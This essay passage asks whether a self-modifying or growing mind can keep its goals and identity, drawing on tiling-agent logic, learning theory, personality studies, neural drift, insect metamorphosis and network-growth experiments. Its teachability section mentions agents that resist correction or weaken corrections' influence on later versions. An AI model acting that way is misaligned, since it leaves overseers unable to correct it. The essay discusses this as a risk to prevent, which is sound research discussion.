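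### A tower with a bottom

Marta might get around this problem by using stronger axioms than her successor. Let T0 be a basic set of axioms. Let T1 be T0 plus the principle that whatever T0 proves is true, let T2 be T1 plus the same principle about T1, and so on. If Marta reasons with T5, she can complete her general argument for a successor that reasons with T4. That successor can approve one that uses T3, and so on down to a mind that uses T0, which can't approve any successor in this way.

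So from level 5, Marta can approve only five rewrites, each to a weaker level. If she makes one rewrite a century, she runs out after five centuries. If she starts at level one million, she can make a million rewrites.

She could also start with a system that contains every finite level. It could approve a successor at any finite level she chose, even 10^100, but the countdown would then begin from that level. Logicians can extend the tower further, to levels above infinitely many others, but every path down it still ends after a finite number of steps.

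Each successor might have more memory and think faster than the last, but its axioms would be weaker. Under this scheme, a mind that grew in other ways would gradually become able to prove less, especially about whether its own reasoning was reliable.

### Partial solutions

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff looked for agents that could approve successors like themselves forever. One of their constructions is an infinite sequence of systems, in which the nth system trusts the next if a search up to the number n finds no contradiction in standard set theory. Each system can do its own search, so if set theory is consistent, each can approve the next and the sequence never ends. But a system can't prove that none of the later searches will find a contradiction, because that would amount to proving set theory consistent.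 Marta could approve each step without ever being able to prove the whole series safe.

In another construction, every successor uses the same axioms. These contain a symbol κ, which stands for some whole number that the agent never learns. They include the assumption that if κ is greater than zero, whatever the axioms prove is true when κ−1 replaces κ. An agent can then prove that all will go well for κ steps, because it trusts its successor's proof that all will go well for κ−1 of them. Its axioms never weaken, but its proofs cover only κ steps.

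Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares reviewed this research in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), named after Vernor Vinge. Their agent has to approve a more intelligent successor without predicting its actions in detail, much as Goertzel's growing mind can model its next stage only roughly. They argue that standard expected utility theory ignores this limitation because it assumes an agent can already evaluate every option. That criticism applies to Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent. Fallenstein and Soares think proofs are a better model because a proof can cover all of a successor's actions without listing them, but they don't expect real agents to rely on proofs alone.

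They also discuss agents that trust their later selves too readily. Suppose Marta has promised to repair her brother's violin at some point. Today she proves that tomorrow's Marta will either repair it or make sure that a later one does, so she puts it off. Every later Marta reasons the same way, and nobody ever repairs the violin. A deadline would prevent this. If Marta also knew how many rewrites she would make before the deadline, she could start high enough in the tower to cover them all. This second remedy isn't available if she lives forever, since no finite level is high enough.

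*Logical Induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, replaces proof with probability. It describes an algorithm that assigns and keeps revising probabilities for mathematical statements it hasn't yet settled, such as that a distant digit of pi is a seven. The probabilities act as prices for bets, and they must be set so that no betting strategy a computer can run efficiently can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount.

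An algorithm that meets this standard comes to trust its future self. If it learns only that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90 per cent, it now gives the statement about 90 per cent or more. Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this, because the algorithm can be highly confident in its later conclusions without proving they are true. But the result holds only in the long run, which can take arbitrarily long. It also applies only to the same algorithm after more computation, not to a redesigned mind. And the trust covers beliefs, not goals, so Marta could accept everything her enlarged self believed and still object to what it did.

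James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) sketches how an agent might prove that its successors will have proofs of safety, instead of proving directly that they will be safe. This seems to require less of the agent's axioms, though someone still has to believe that what the successors prove is true.

### When a growing mind can still learn

A mind could keep its goal through every rewrite and still lose the ability to learn from experience. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove a condition for keeping that ability.

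Suppose Marta wants to learn to recognise cracked violins from examples labelled "cracked" or "sound". Her possible models are the rules she could use to sort them. Wang and colleagues measure the capacity of a set of rules by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. Suppose her rules all have the form "a violin is cracked if it is more than k years old". She can label any single violin either way by choosing k. But no choice of k labels the younger of two violins cracked and the older one sound, so this set of rules has a capacity of one.

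A learning guarantee gives a number of examples that is enough for the margin of error and level of confidence Marta chooses. With at least that many examples, her rule will, with that confidence, be within the margin of the best rule in the set. The guarantee is distribution-free if the same number is enough wherever the violins come from, provided each example is drawn independently from the same source.

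A set of rules is reachable if Marta could arrive at it through changes she would accept. By the theorem, the distribution-free guarantee survives self-modification if and only if there is a finite number K such that every reachable set has capacity at most K.

Suppose first that there is such a limit. With m examples, each rule's error on those examples is within about √(K/m) of its true error, for all the rules at once. A rule that does well on the examples will therefore do nearly as well on new ones. The same K covers every set Marta might reach, so the guarantee holds whatever changes she makes.

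For this half of the proof, Wang and colleagues also assume that all the reachable sets fit inside a single family with a capacity of at most K. Without this assumption, Marta could look at her examples first and then switch to a set containing only a rule that had memorised them. That set would have a capacity of zero, but its rule could be useless for new violins.

If there is no limit, then for every number k, Marta can reach a set of rules that can label some k examples in every possible way. Knowing the labels of some of these examples doesn't help her predict the rest, so the number of examples she needs grows in proportion to k. Since k can be as large as we like, no fixed number of examples is enough for every set she might reach.

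Wang and colleagues also show how an agent could lose the guarantee through changes that each look like an improvement. They consider an agent that accepts any change it can prove will immediately raise its utility. Its utility rewards a better fit to past examples and gives at least a small bonus for extra capacity. If there is always a change that adds capacity and fits the examples perfectly, the agent will keep making such changes forever. The bonus makes this outcome almost inevitable, and not every agent would have one, but the theorem applies whatever causes the capacity to grow.

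Memory can grow without limit even when capacity is bounded. To learn the rule about old violins, Marta has to store the cutoff k, and larger cutoffs take more digits, but the capacity of the set stays at one. Wang and colleagues show that moving to a substrate with a fixed number of memory states can make rules like this impossible to learn, because the learner has fewer states than there are possible cutoffs.

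### Two gates and a rising limit

To keep the guarantee, Wang and colleagues propose that every change pass two gates. The new rule must beat the old one by a set margin on examples set aside for testing, and the new set of rules must stay within the capacity limit. If the test can misjudge each rule's error by up to ε, the margin must be at least 2ε plus some further amount τ. Then, with high probability, each accepted change reduces the true error by at least τ.

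This also limits the number of changes. If Marta starts with an error of 40 per cent, the best rule within the limit has an error of 10 per cent, and τ is one percentage point, she can make at most thirty changes. To keep changing forever, she has to raise the capacity limit, accept smaller gains or find new things to learn.

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on artificial data by letting a simple model fit increasingly complicated curves. Without the gates, the model kept growing and got 40.9 per cent of new examples wrong, while with both gates it stopped early and got 35.0 per cent wrong. The second figure could hardly have been lower, because they had flipped 35 per cent of the labels at random. In another experiment, they kept the set of rules fixed and varied the length of training. Training without a limit widened the gap between performance on the training examples and on new ones.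 These small tests illustrate the theorem but don't show how large self-modifying systems behave.

A capacity limit that rises only as data accumulates gets around part of the theorem. Wang and colleagues suggest a limit proportional to √m, where m is the number of examples. Ignoring constants, 10,000 examples would allow a capacity K of 100 and an error term √(K/m) of 0.1. With 100 million examples, the capacity could be 10,000 and the error term would fall to 0.01. So Marta's capacity could eventually pass any fixed number while her predictions became more reliable. If her capacity grew in proportion to her data, the error term would stop shrinking.

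But no finite K would hold over her whole life, so the strict guarantee would still fail. If a pattern required a capacity of one million, Marta would need 10^12 examples before her limit allowed her to fit it, and other patterns would need even more, so no single number of examples would be enough for all of them. She would keep only the weaker guarantee that she would eventually learn any pattern within her growing reach.

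The schedule also limits how fast she can grow. If her data doubled every century, the square-root rule would let her capacity grow by about 41 per cent a century. If her capacity doubled every century while her data arrived at a constant rate, her capacity would soon outgrow her data.

### Invariants that are refined along the way

In the follow-up paper *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that a self-modifying system should above all remain teachable. They mean that new information and corrections can still alter how it thinks and acts in general after any series of permitted changes. This is almost the opposite of Omohundro's picture, in which the agent keeps its goal by resisting correction. If Marta stayed teachable, someone could still change her mind about honesty after three thousand years.

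Teachability may be as hard to preserve as a goal is. An agent could find corrections a nuisance and reduce their influence on its later selves, while still behaving well in familiar situations. To prevent this, the paper proposes protecting part of the agent's capacity for learning and rejecting any change that makes the agent too hard to correct. But an agent that can rewrite those protections can remove them, so something outside its control may have to enforce them. In a small experiment in the paper, the average accuracy a model gained from correction fell from 0.0050 to 0.0044 after extra training. That difference is much smaller than the variation between runs, so the experiment is very weak evidence.

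Bukatin doubts that anyone can write down the right invariant at the start. He argues that a self-modifying system will have to discover and refine its invariants as it develops, together with everyone they affect, and will often satisfy them only approximately. Above all, it needs to preserve a fair way of revising them. Marta might change her definition of honesty over time, but she could keep consulting the people who rely on her about what honesty requires.

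He also thinks researchers have paid too much attention to the obstacle from Löb's theorem. Even a correct proof can fail, because the axioms may describe the world badly or someone may apply the proof incorrectly. On his view, the obstacle is only one of many reasons proofs can't give complete safety, and systems will also need tests and continuous checks. He suggests running a new component slowly at first, or adding it to only a few copies, and perhaps keeping some older versions running unchanged.

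This is a reasonable criticism of relying on proof alone, but tests also have a problem over an endless series of changes. Bukatin notes that the chance of disaster at each rewrite has to keep falling fast enough, just as Marta's yearly losses had to for any of her early features to last. Her methods of checking would have to keep improving, and each successor would have to care as much as she did about improving them.

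Bukatin hopes that some values will last because every generation has its own reason to keep them. In a society of minds that keep changing, any member might one day be weaker than the others. A rule that protects all sentient beings would therefore protect each member from being left out later. This gives a growing mind a reason to keep the rule even if it doesn't trust its ancestors. But the reason is weaker for a mind so far ahead of the others that it never expects to need their protection.

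### How far ideal agents resemble minds

The agent in the goal-preservation theorem knows exactly what it wants. Its goal is separate from everything else in it, as in Carlsmith's paperclip robot, and it never faces an ontological crisis. Marta probably has no separate goal that she could copy into a new mind. She might also want to change some of her values because she disapproves of them. A realistic agent can't want this, because it has no standard other than its goal by which to judge that goal.

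Löb's theorem applies to minds that insist on proof from their own axioms, and people don't require such proof. Marta already trusts the conclusions she'll reach tomorrow, because her reasoning has usually served her well. She could trust an enlarged successor on similar grounds after watching it work for a while. The theorem wouldn't stop her from growing, but each new enlargement would take the successor further from the observed cases on which she based her trust.

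The learning theorem is closer to actual minds, since people and machines both learn from limited experience. But it assumes that examples are independent and come from a source that never changes, whereas a person's choices affect what she sees next, and the world changes around her. It also requires success with every possible source of data, while Marta has to learn about only one world. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often learn well without meeting the theorem's conditions, but reply that a system that expands hundreds of times accumulates risk. This is plausible, but their experiments are too small to establish it. If Marta's capacity grew too large for her data, she would lose the guarantee but might still learn well if the world happened to suit the way she had grown.

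## What studies of people and animals show

Researchers have measured what stays the same as people change a great deal between school and retirement, as the neurons behind a mouse's skills shift from week to week, and as some insects rebuild their brains when they become adults. Nobody has observed a mind growing without limit. These studies last from weeks to six decades, and the brains they follow all stay within fixed bounds, so the results can't show that any feature would last forever.

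### Personality over half a century

Psychologists can study whether people who were more conscientious than most of their classmates at sixteen still are at sixty-six. They measure this stability with a correlation, which is close to 1 if people keep their rank order and 0 if the early order doesn't help predict the later one. They can also measure how the average level of a trait changes. The average can change even if the order doesn't, since a whole class could become calmer without anyone changing rank.

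In about 1950, teachers in Scotland rated 1,208 pupils, aged around 14, on six characteristics, including perseverance, originality and conscientiousness, using a five-point scale for each. For *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (2016), Harris, Brett and colleagues traced the survivors, and 174 agreed to take part at about 77. These participants rated themselves on the same scales and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. Harris and colleagues left out three people with dementia and found no significant positive correlation between the early and late ratings of any characteristic, with the highest correlation at 0.12.

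*Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) found more stability. It studied 1,795 Americans who described themselves in a questionnaire in 1960, at an average age of 16, and again fifty years later. The correlation between their earlier and later scores averaged 0.23 across ten traits, or 0.31 after correcting for the questionnaires' imprecision. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.31 means the calmer of two randomly chosen teenagers has about a 60 per cent chance of still being the calmer one fifty years later, compared with 50 per cent by chance alone.

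The two results differ less than they seem to. As Damian and colleagues point out, the Scottish study relied on single questions and compared ratings from different people. Even at 77, the participants and those who knew them well agreed only moderately, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.48. If two people's ratings of someone at the same time typically correlate at 0.4, and the trait itself has a stability of 0.3 over the decades, the expected correlation between a teacher's rating and someone else's rating sixty years later is 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12. In a sample of 171, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance. So Harris and colleagues could easily have missed stability as weak as Damian and colleagues found. But most of the Scottish correlations were below 0.12 and some were negative, so the data fit an absence of stability just as well.

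Harris and colleagues also tried a more elaborate model, which combined the two late ratings and adjusted for the general leanings of each group of raters. It estimated stability at 0.26 for steadiness of mood and 0.22 for conscientiousness, though the figure for conscientiousness fell just short of statistical significance. The other four characteristics showed no clear stability. Harris and colleagues warn that the model's strong assumptions make it more likely to find stability.

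In the American study, the average person became much calmer, more responsible and more considerate with age. Calmness rose by about one standard deviation, which would put a typical 66-year-old above roughly five-sixths of the 16-year-olds. On any one trait, about 60 per cent of people showed no change larger than measurement error could explain. But only 2 per cent showed no such change on any of the ten traits, and only 0.2 per cent changed on all ten. If these figures applied to Marta, she would have a fair chance of keeping one trait she named in advance and almost no chance of keeping all ten.

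Damian and colleagues also looked at each person's pattern of traits, such as whether someone who was tidier than she was sociable at 16 was still that way at 66. The average correlation between a person's early and late patterns was 0.37, but it was still 0.25 when they paired teenagers with randomly chosen older people, because most people have fairly similar patterns. Once they subtracted the average pattern, the correlation was 0.17 for real pairs and 0.01 for random ones. Much of what looks like a person's lasting character is therefore shared by most people, which makes it a weak sign of survival, just as a stranger's honesty does not make her a continuation of Marta.

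Both studies began in adolescence, when personality is still settling. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis of studies published since 2005, pools data on the relative stability of traits in 178,503 people. Stability rises through early life, with little sign of a further rise after 25. Adults' relative stability is much higher over shorter periods. Atherton, Sutin and colleagues (2021), in *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife*, followed 1,110 Mexican-origin adults for up to 12 years and found correlations of 0.66 to 0.80 between earlier and later trait scores. Harris and colleagues cite an older study in which 99 men took the same personality test in middle age and thirty years later, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.74, depending on the trait.

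How these correlations change after the first fifty years matters most for an endless life. If stability falls by the same fraction every year, as Marta's early features do when she loses one per cent annually, then 0.31 after fifty years becomes 0.10 after a century and less than 0.00001 after five centuries. But Damian and colleagues cite a model in which the correlation levels off at about 0.20, before any correction for measurement error, because steady influences such as genes keep drawing people back towards their own typical level. The model rests on data from intervals of thirty years or less. The uncorrected correlation of 0.23 after fifty years fits the model's prediction well, but fifty years is too short to tell a plateau from a slow decline.

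Even if the plateau is real, it may not help a mind that grows without limit. In the model, a trait lasts partly because something underneath it stays the same. If Marta moved to a new substrate, she might remove whatever had kept her traits stable.

### Skills that outlast the neurons behind them

Questionnaires can show that a trait stays the same, but not what happens in the brain meanwhile. In animals, researchers can record from the same brain areas for weeks, and they have found that a skill may stay constant while the neurons involved in it change. They call this representational drift.

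*Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, a 2026 paper, describes the best-known experiment. Driscoll and colleagues recorded neurons in the parietal cortex of mice that had already learned to run a T-shaped maze almost perfectly. Each neuron tended to fire most when the mouse was at a particular place in the maze, and these places gradually shifted over time. The team trained decoders, programs that learn to read neural activity, on one day's recordings. The decoders did worse on recordings from more distant days, although the mice ran the maze as well as ever.

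*Stable task information from an unstable neural population* notes that drift occurs in brain areas needed for the task, long after the animal has learned it. This suggests that the shifting neurons are involved in the skill. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* lists other places where researchers have found drift, including the hippocampus, areas for smell, hearing and vision, and the motor cortex of macaques.

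A skill could survive this in at least two ways. First, the changes might cancel out. Suppose a mouse turns left whenever the combined activity of two neurons reaches ten. If the neurons contribute three and seven this week, and six and four next week, the mouse still turns at the right moment. With thousands of neurons, many different changes could leave the result the same.

Alternatively, the whole pattern might rotate. Individual neurons would then change their roles while the relations between the brain's states stayed the same, much as two of Egan's arrows keep the angle between them when someone carries them together. According to *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, also from 2026, earlier work found that drift within single brain regions is consistent with this kind of change. But any part of the brain that relied on the old orientation would misread the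 new one unless it adjusted too.

Some of the brain's representations drift more than others. *Memory engram stability and flexibility*, a 2024 review, describes memories that seem to stay in the same groups of neurons. It also notes that researchers disagree about whether drift is a defect the brain has to compensate for, a process that lets the brain keep learning, or a way of marking when something happened. *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex* reports that a single neuron can keep its response to one kind of image while its response to more naturalistic scenes changes. So whether a representation stays constant depends partly on what is being represented, as well as on which cells represent it.

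Drift is good evidence that a skill does not depend on particular cells keeping the same job, which should encourage anyone who hopes to replace a brain's parts gradually. But the mice kept running the maze, and each run may have refreshed the skill, as Marta's reviews refresh her memories. Drift also occurs in a brain of roughly constant size, so it doesn't show what would happen if the brain became a thousand times larger.

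The failing decoders also suggest a problem with partial backups. Suppose Marta recorded one small region of her brain and restored that region from the record ten years later. If the rest of her brain had adjusted to the region's drift in the meantime, the restored region might no longer work with it, even though the record was exact.

### What insects remember after metamorphosis

Metamorphosis changes a brain far more than drift does. Blackiston, Silva Casey and Weiss (2008), in *Retention of Memory through Metamorphosis*, tested whether a moth can remember what it learned as a caterpillar. They trained tobacco hornworm caterpillars to avoid the smell of ethyl acetate, a solvent. Eight times in one day, they released the smell for ten seconds and then added a mild electric shock. The next day, they let each caterpillar crawl towards either fresh air or the smell, and 78 per cent of the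 41 trained caterpillars chose fresh air. Caterpillars that had received only the shock or only the smell had no preference.

Blackiston and colleagues tested 27 of the surviving animals four to five weeks after training, when they had become moths, and 77 per cent still chose fresh air. Traces of the chemical could not explain this, because washing the pupae of trained animals did not remove the aversion and applying the chemical to the pupae of untrained ones did not create it.

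The timing of the training mattered. A hornworm passes through five stages as a caterpillar, and these moths had learned the aversion in the fifth. Others learned it in the third stage and still avoided the smell in the fifth, but showed no aversion as moths. This second group had only 15 moths, so a weak aversion could have gone unnoticed. Blackiston and colleagues suggest that the early memory depended on connections that metamorphosis destroys, while the later memory depended on neurons that form just before metamorphosis and survive it.

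Truman, Price and colleagues (2023), in *Metamorphosis of memory circuits in Drosophila reveals a strategy for evolving a larval brain*, looked for connections between neurons that survive metamorphosis in the fruit fly. Flies learn about smells in a pair of brain structures called mushroom bodies. Input neurons bring in signals of reward or punishment, and output neurons steer the fly towards or away from a smell. The simplest way to carry a memory into adulthood would be for an input neuron to stay paired with the same output neuron.

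Truman and colleagues worked out what happens to 28 of the 32 types of input and output neurons that serve the parts of the larva's mushroom bodies where this learning takes place. Some die, some connect to different parts of the adult mushroom bodies, and some leave to join unrelated circuits. None of the larva's pairs of input and output neurons remains in the adult. Seven output neurons with known wiring work in both the larva and the adult. Of the 42 possible connections among them, only three exist at both stages, about as many as expected by chance.

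Poppinga, Mika and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence for aversive associative olfactory memory through metamorphosis in Drosophila*, taught fruit fly larvae to avoid a smell by pairing it with electric shocks or very salty food. The larvae remembered the lesson five hours later but showed no sign of it as adults, even when genetic changes largely stopped the main neurons of the mushroom bodies from losing their larval branches. An experiment in the 1990s had found that flies do keep such a memory. Poppinga and colleagues tested slightly older adults, so they cannot rule out a memory that fades within the first few days of adulthood.

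The moth and fly results can both be right. Truman and colleagues warn against applying their findings to other insects. Butterflies and beetles spend longer developing in the egg than flies do and hatch with more complex brains, so more of their larval neurons may be able to keep the same role in the adult. The methods also differ. A moth's choice of fresh air shows that some trace of the lesson survived, but not where. The map of the fly's neurons rules out one simple way for a memory to survive, but not more complicated ones. The behavioural results make those less likely too, at least for this kind of memory in flies.

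Metamorphosis is one of the closest things in nature to a mind suddenly growing. Thum and Gerber (2023), in *The making of a maggot brain*, note that a fly larva has only about a tenth as many working neurons as an adult. They think its memories are probably wiped out or at least heavily reconfigured. But the fly's way of learning seems to survive, since some of the brain's general layout stays the same. Both larvae and adults learn about rewards in one region of the mushroom bodies and about punishments in another.

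The moth keeps at least one thing the caterpillar learned and has to act on it with a new body, which fits Levin's view that later selves reinterpret old memories. But avoiding a smell is a very simple memory, and its survival reveals little about what happens to the rest of the caterpillar's experience. Judging from the two insects, whether a memory survives a drastic enlargement may depend less on the size of the change than on which connections it leaves intact.

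### What people think makes someone the same

Other researchers have asked people which changes turn someone into a different person. Their surveys measure judgments about identity, which could be wrong. On a reductionist view, some of these judgments may be neither right nor wrong. The results are still useful because they show what people would want to protect and whom they would still accept as a friend or relative after a large change.

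Memory matters when people judge whether someone is still the same person. *The moral self and moral duties* describes an experiment in which participants considered an imaginary case where surgeons transplant the brain of a patient named Jim into another body. Participants judged that the patient was still Jim if his memories survived, but not if the operation erased them. In 2014, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols compared memory with other parts of the mind. According to *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics*, they used several imaginary cases, including a version of the brain transplant, and people treated moral traits as the most important part of identity.

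In 2015, Strohminger and Nichols studied real changes in people. They asked 248 relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement, how the patients had changed and whether they still seemed like the same people. *Putting your money where your self is* reports that changes in the patients' morality strongly predicted how much their identity seemed to have changed. The relatives had known the patients for years, so their answers are stronger evidence than reactions to a short story. But the same relatives judged both the moral change and the change in identity, so someone hurt by a husband's new cruelty might have exaggerated both.

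Moral changes may not be the only ones that strongly affect perceived identity. *The Aesthetic Self* reports that changes in people's taste in music and art can also have a large effect, although earlier studies had found aesthetic traits less central than moral ones. In the newer experiments, each participant considered only one change and first said how important that area of life was to them, which may have led them to imagine the change more vividly. The apparent importance of a trait seems to depend partly on how researchers ask about it, so Marta should be cautious about using such rankings to decide which parts of herself to protect.

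### Improvement, enhancement and the future self

According to More, an improvement weakens the connection to an earlier self as much as an equally large decline, but most people do not judge identity that way. In 2015, Kevin Tobia had some people read about a kind man who became cruel after a brain injury, and others about a cruel man who became kind. Those who read about the decline were more inclined to say that the man was no longer the same person. More could reply that his claim is about how much of a person remains, not how people judge it.

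A plausible explanation for the difference is that people assume there was a good person underneath all along, so a cruel man who becomes kind seems to have discovered who he was. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated two older experiments with 803 Americans and confirmed that people see morally good changes as truer to a person's real self than bad ones. They did not repeat Tobia's experiment, so the link between the two findings is a conjecture.

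This habit of judgment could mislead a growing mind. If Marta approved of every change to herself, each might feel like a step towards her true self, however little remained of who she was at thirty. Friends who shared her new values could make the same mistake, while friends who still held her old values might see the same changes as a decline.

People are more willing to enhance some parts of themselves than others. In 2008, Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin asked healthy young people about drugs that would improve various abilities. They were much more reluctant to take a drug for a trait they considered fundamental to the self, such as ease with other people, than one for a trait like concentration. In effect, many of them preferred to add abilities while keeping their fundamental traits the same. But their reluctance depended on the wording. When an advertisement said that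 a drug would enable the person's real self rather than enhance it, interest in changing the fundamental traits rose, and the preference for changing the others disappeared. Someone who wants to keep certain traits constant should therefore probably decide which ones before seeing enhancements advertised.

People may expect to change less than they will. In 2013, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much these would change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than slightly older people remembered. Quoidbach and his colleagues called this the end of history illusion. But remembered change is an imperfect standard, because people can exaggerate how different they used to be.

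For *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (2026), Wright, Krämer and colleagues asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change, on average, between the ages of 15 and 90. The participants placed all five major personality traits among the seven most stable. But in eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries, the researchers found that average personality traits changed about as much as, and often more than, life satisfaction, self-esteem and income. Wright and colleagues asked about people in general, whereas Quoidbach and his colleagues asked participants about their own futures, but both sets of results suggest that people underestimate how much personality changes.

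Wright and colleagues also distinguish a trait's net change over a lifetime from the total of its changes along the way. Average conscientiousness was about half a standard deviation higher at 90 than at 15, but its yearly rises and falls added up to 1.9 standard deviations. Some of that total may be noise, since random errors in the yearly estimates add to it instead of cancelling out. Still, a comparison of Marta at thirty with Marta at three thousand could miss much of the change in between, such as a thousand years she spent as a liar before becoming as honest as she had been at thirty.

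Underestimating change is a particular problem for Goertzel's plan, in which a mind grows only as fast as it can foresee its next stage. If Marta's forecasts resemble those of the people in these studies, she will think she understands the next stage before she does. She could correct for this by writing down how she expects each enlargement to change her and comparing that with what happens. If she consistently predicted too little change, she could take smaller steps.

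Philosophers, who have thought about these cases more than most people, also disagree. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 54 per cent of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would die if a digital emulation replaced her brain, and 27 per cent the view that she would survive. The question was not about growth, so someone who thinks uploading is fatal could still believe that Marta would survive if her mind grew gradually for three thousand years in the brain she was born with.

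## Experiments on artificial networks and agents that are enlarged or modify themselves

Researchers can enlarge an artificial neural network, check what has changed and enlarge it again, which nobody can do with a person's brain. For more than ten years, they have known how to make a network larger without changing any of its answers.

### Enlarging a network without changing what it does

An artificial neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit turns the numbers it receives into a single output and sends it to units in the next layer through connections, each of which multiplies the output by a number called its weight. To train the network, researchers give it examples and repeatedly adjust the weights by small amounts to reduce its errors.

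Suppose that, for some input, a unit has an output of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, so it contributes 6. Two copies with the same incoming weights, each with an outgoing weight of 1.5, can replace it. Each copy has an output of 2 and contributes 3, so together they still contribute 6. Both copies always have the output that the original would have had, so the larger network produces exactly the same outputs as the original network for every other input too.

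Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, used this method to widen whole layers, and also deepened networks by inserting layers that initially output exactly what they receive. Other methods add parts whose outgoing weights start at zero. In *Successive Capacity Growth* (2026), for example, a new part copies the internal weights of an existing one but contributes nothing until training changes its outgoing weights.

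Because the two copies have the same weights, training adjusts them in the same way. If it raises one outgoing weight from 1.5 to 1.6, it raises the other too, and the pair does only what a single unit with an outgoing weight of 3.2 could do. If Marta grew like this, she would have more neurons but no new abilities. Unless the training method is random enough to separate the copies, Chen and colleagues add a little noise to the incoming weights of one of them. If the noise changes that copy's output from 2 to 2.01 while both outgoing weights are 1.5, the pair contributes 6.015 instead of 6. This changes the network's behaviour slightly, but the network can then use its new unit.

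They tested the method on a network that recognises images. They trained a version with about 30 per cent of the usual number of weights in most layers, widened it to full size and continued training it. It reached the same accuracy as a full-sized network trained from scratch, in less time. They hoped the method would help systems that learn throughout their lives and outgrow their original size. *Towards Training Recurrent Neural Networks for Lifelong Learning* (2018) was a first attempt to use it that way.

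### Growing language models

Researchers now enlarge language models mainly to save computing. In *Beyond Sunk Costs*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) expanded a model from 17 billion to 70 billion weights using a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The enlarged model's average accuracy on a range of tests was 10.6 per cent higher than that of a model trained from scratch with the same additional computing. When they also counted the computing already used to train the smaller model, enlarging the model worked about as well as training from scratch, or slightly better.

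The model was a mixture of experts, in which each input passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. In smaller trials, copying the experts with a little noise added gave about 1 per cent better accuracy than copying them exactly. Adding experts with random weights was much worse, so the enlarged model benefited from what the small one had learned.

An enlarged model doesn't have to start out behaving exactly like the old one. In *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) worked with models of up to 1.2 billion weights. They shrank every inherited weight to 40 per cent of its value, set the new ones to zero and added noise to all of them. The model recovered the lost performance within a few training steps and then learned faster than one that initially matched the old model exactly.

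Mallik and colleagues found that doubling a model's size was the most reliable choice. Larger increases helped less, and beyond a certain point the enlarged model did no better than one trained from scratch. They attribute this to a form of dilution, in which larger increases leave the old model as a smaller fraction of the new one, and measurements of the network's internal structure look more like those of a network that did not start from a smaller model. The team studied single enlargements, so it is unknown whether ten doublings would preserve more of the old structure than a single thousandfold increase.

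Two enlarged networks can also behave identically at first and then learn differently. Unlu (2026), in *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth*, doubled the width of a tiny model with 8.5 million weights. One method copied every unit. Another kept the original in one half of the network and left the other half silent. Both preserved the original's behaviour exactly. After 16 steps of training, the copied version was ahead. After 128 steps, the copied version was still ahead when training included some randomness, but the half-silent version was ahead when training followed a fixed order. The experiment was small, with only two starting models.

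### What later training changes

Lok (2026), in *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, measured how much of a model's behaviour survives enlargement. Lok started with a 12-layer model of 253 million weights, trained on encyclopedia articles, and added 36 layers after the original ones, bringing the total to 857 million weights. Each new layer had a gate, a number that multiplies the layer's contribution, and all the gates started at zero. On a test batch, the largest difference between the outputs of the original and enlarged models was 0.00.

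Lok then trained the new layers on other material, including books and computer code. Afterwards, the model's perplexity on encyclopedia text rose from 28 to 481. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each point, so the model had become very bad at predicting the kind of text it was first trained on.

Lok had frozen the original weights, so they had not changed. The first 12 layers still performed the same computation as before, but their output now passed through 36 layers that had adapted to something else. Setting the gates back to zero would have fully restored the old model.

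This is a problem for anyone who hopes to expand their mind while keeping a core of it unchanged. Marta's original mind could survive intact inside a larger one but no longer determine anything she says. To keep her honesty, she would have to protect her original mind's influence on her actions as well as the mind itself.

The new layers kept their added capacity for learning, although the model lost its earlier skill. Lok counted the independent ways in which small adjustments to these layers could change the model's output. There were 36 after the enlargement and still 36 after all the later training.

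### The conflict between keeping and learning

Networks forget old skills because the same weights often serve several tasks. Suppose one weight serves two tasks, and its best value is 3 for the old task and 5 for the new one. The error on each task is the squared distance between the weight and that task's best value. If a share s of the training examples comes from the old task, the average error is lowest when the weight is 5 − 2s.

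| Share of old examples | Weight | Error on old task | Error on new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 10% | 4.8 | 3.24 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 0.04 | 3.24 |
| 100% | 3 | 0 | 4 |

With one weight, no mixture brings both errors to zero. A second weight would solve the problem if the network could identify the current task and use the right weight for it. Lok's model had many new weights, but it sent encyclopedia text through the layers trained on other data.

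Mixing old examples into the new training is a common remedy for forgetting, and Lok notes that it can work even in a network of fixed size. But it doesn't always work. In a separate run, Lok trained all the enlarged model's weights on new material mixed with some old articles, and perplexity on the old material still rose from 25.9 to 127. The kind of training may also matter, since *the path not taken* reports that reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a score, causes less forgetting than training on worked examples.

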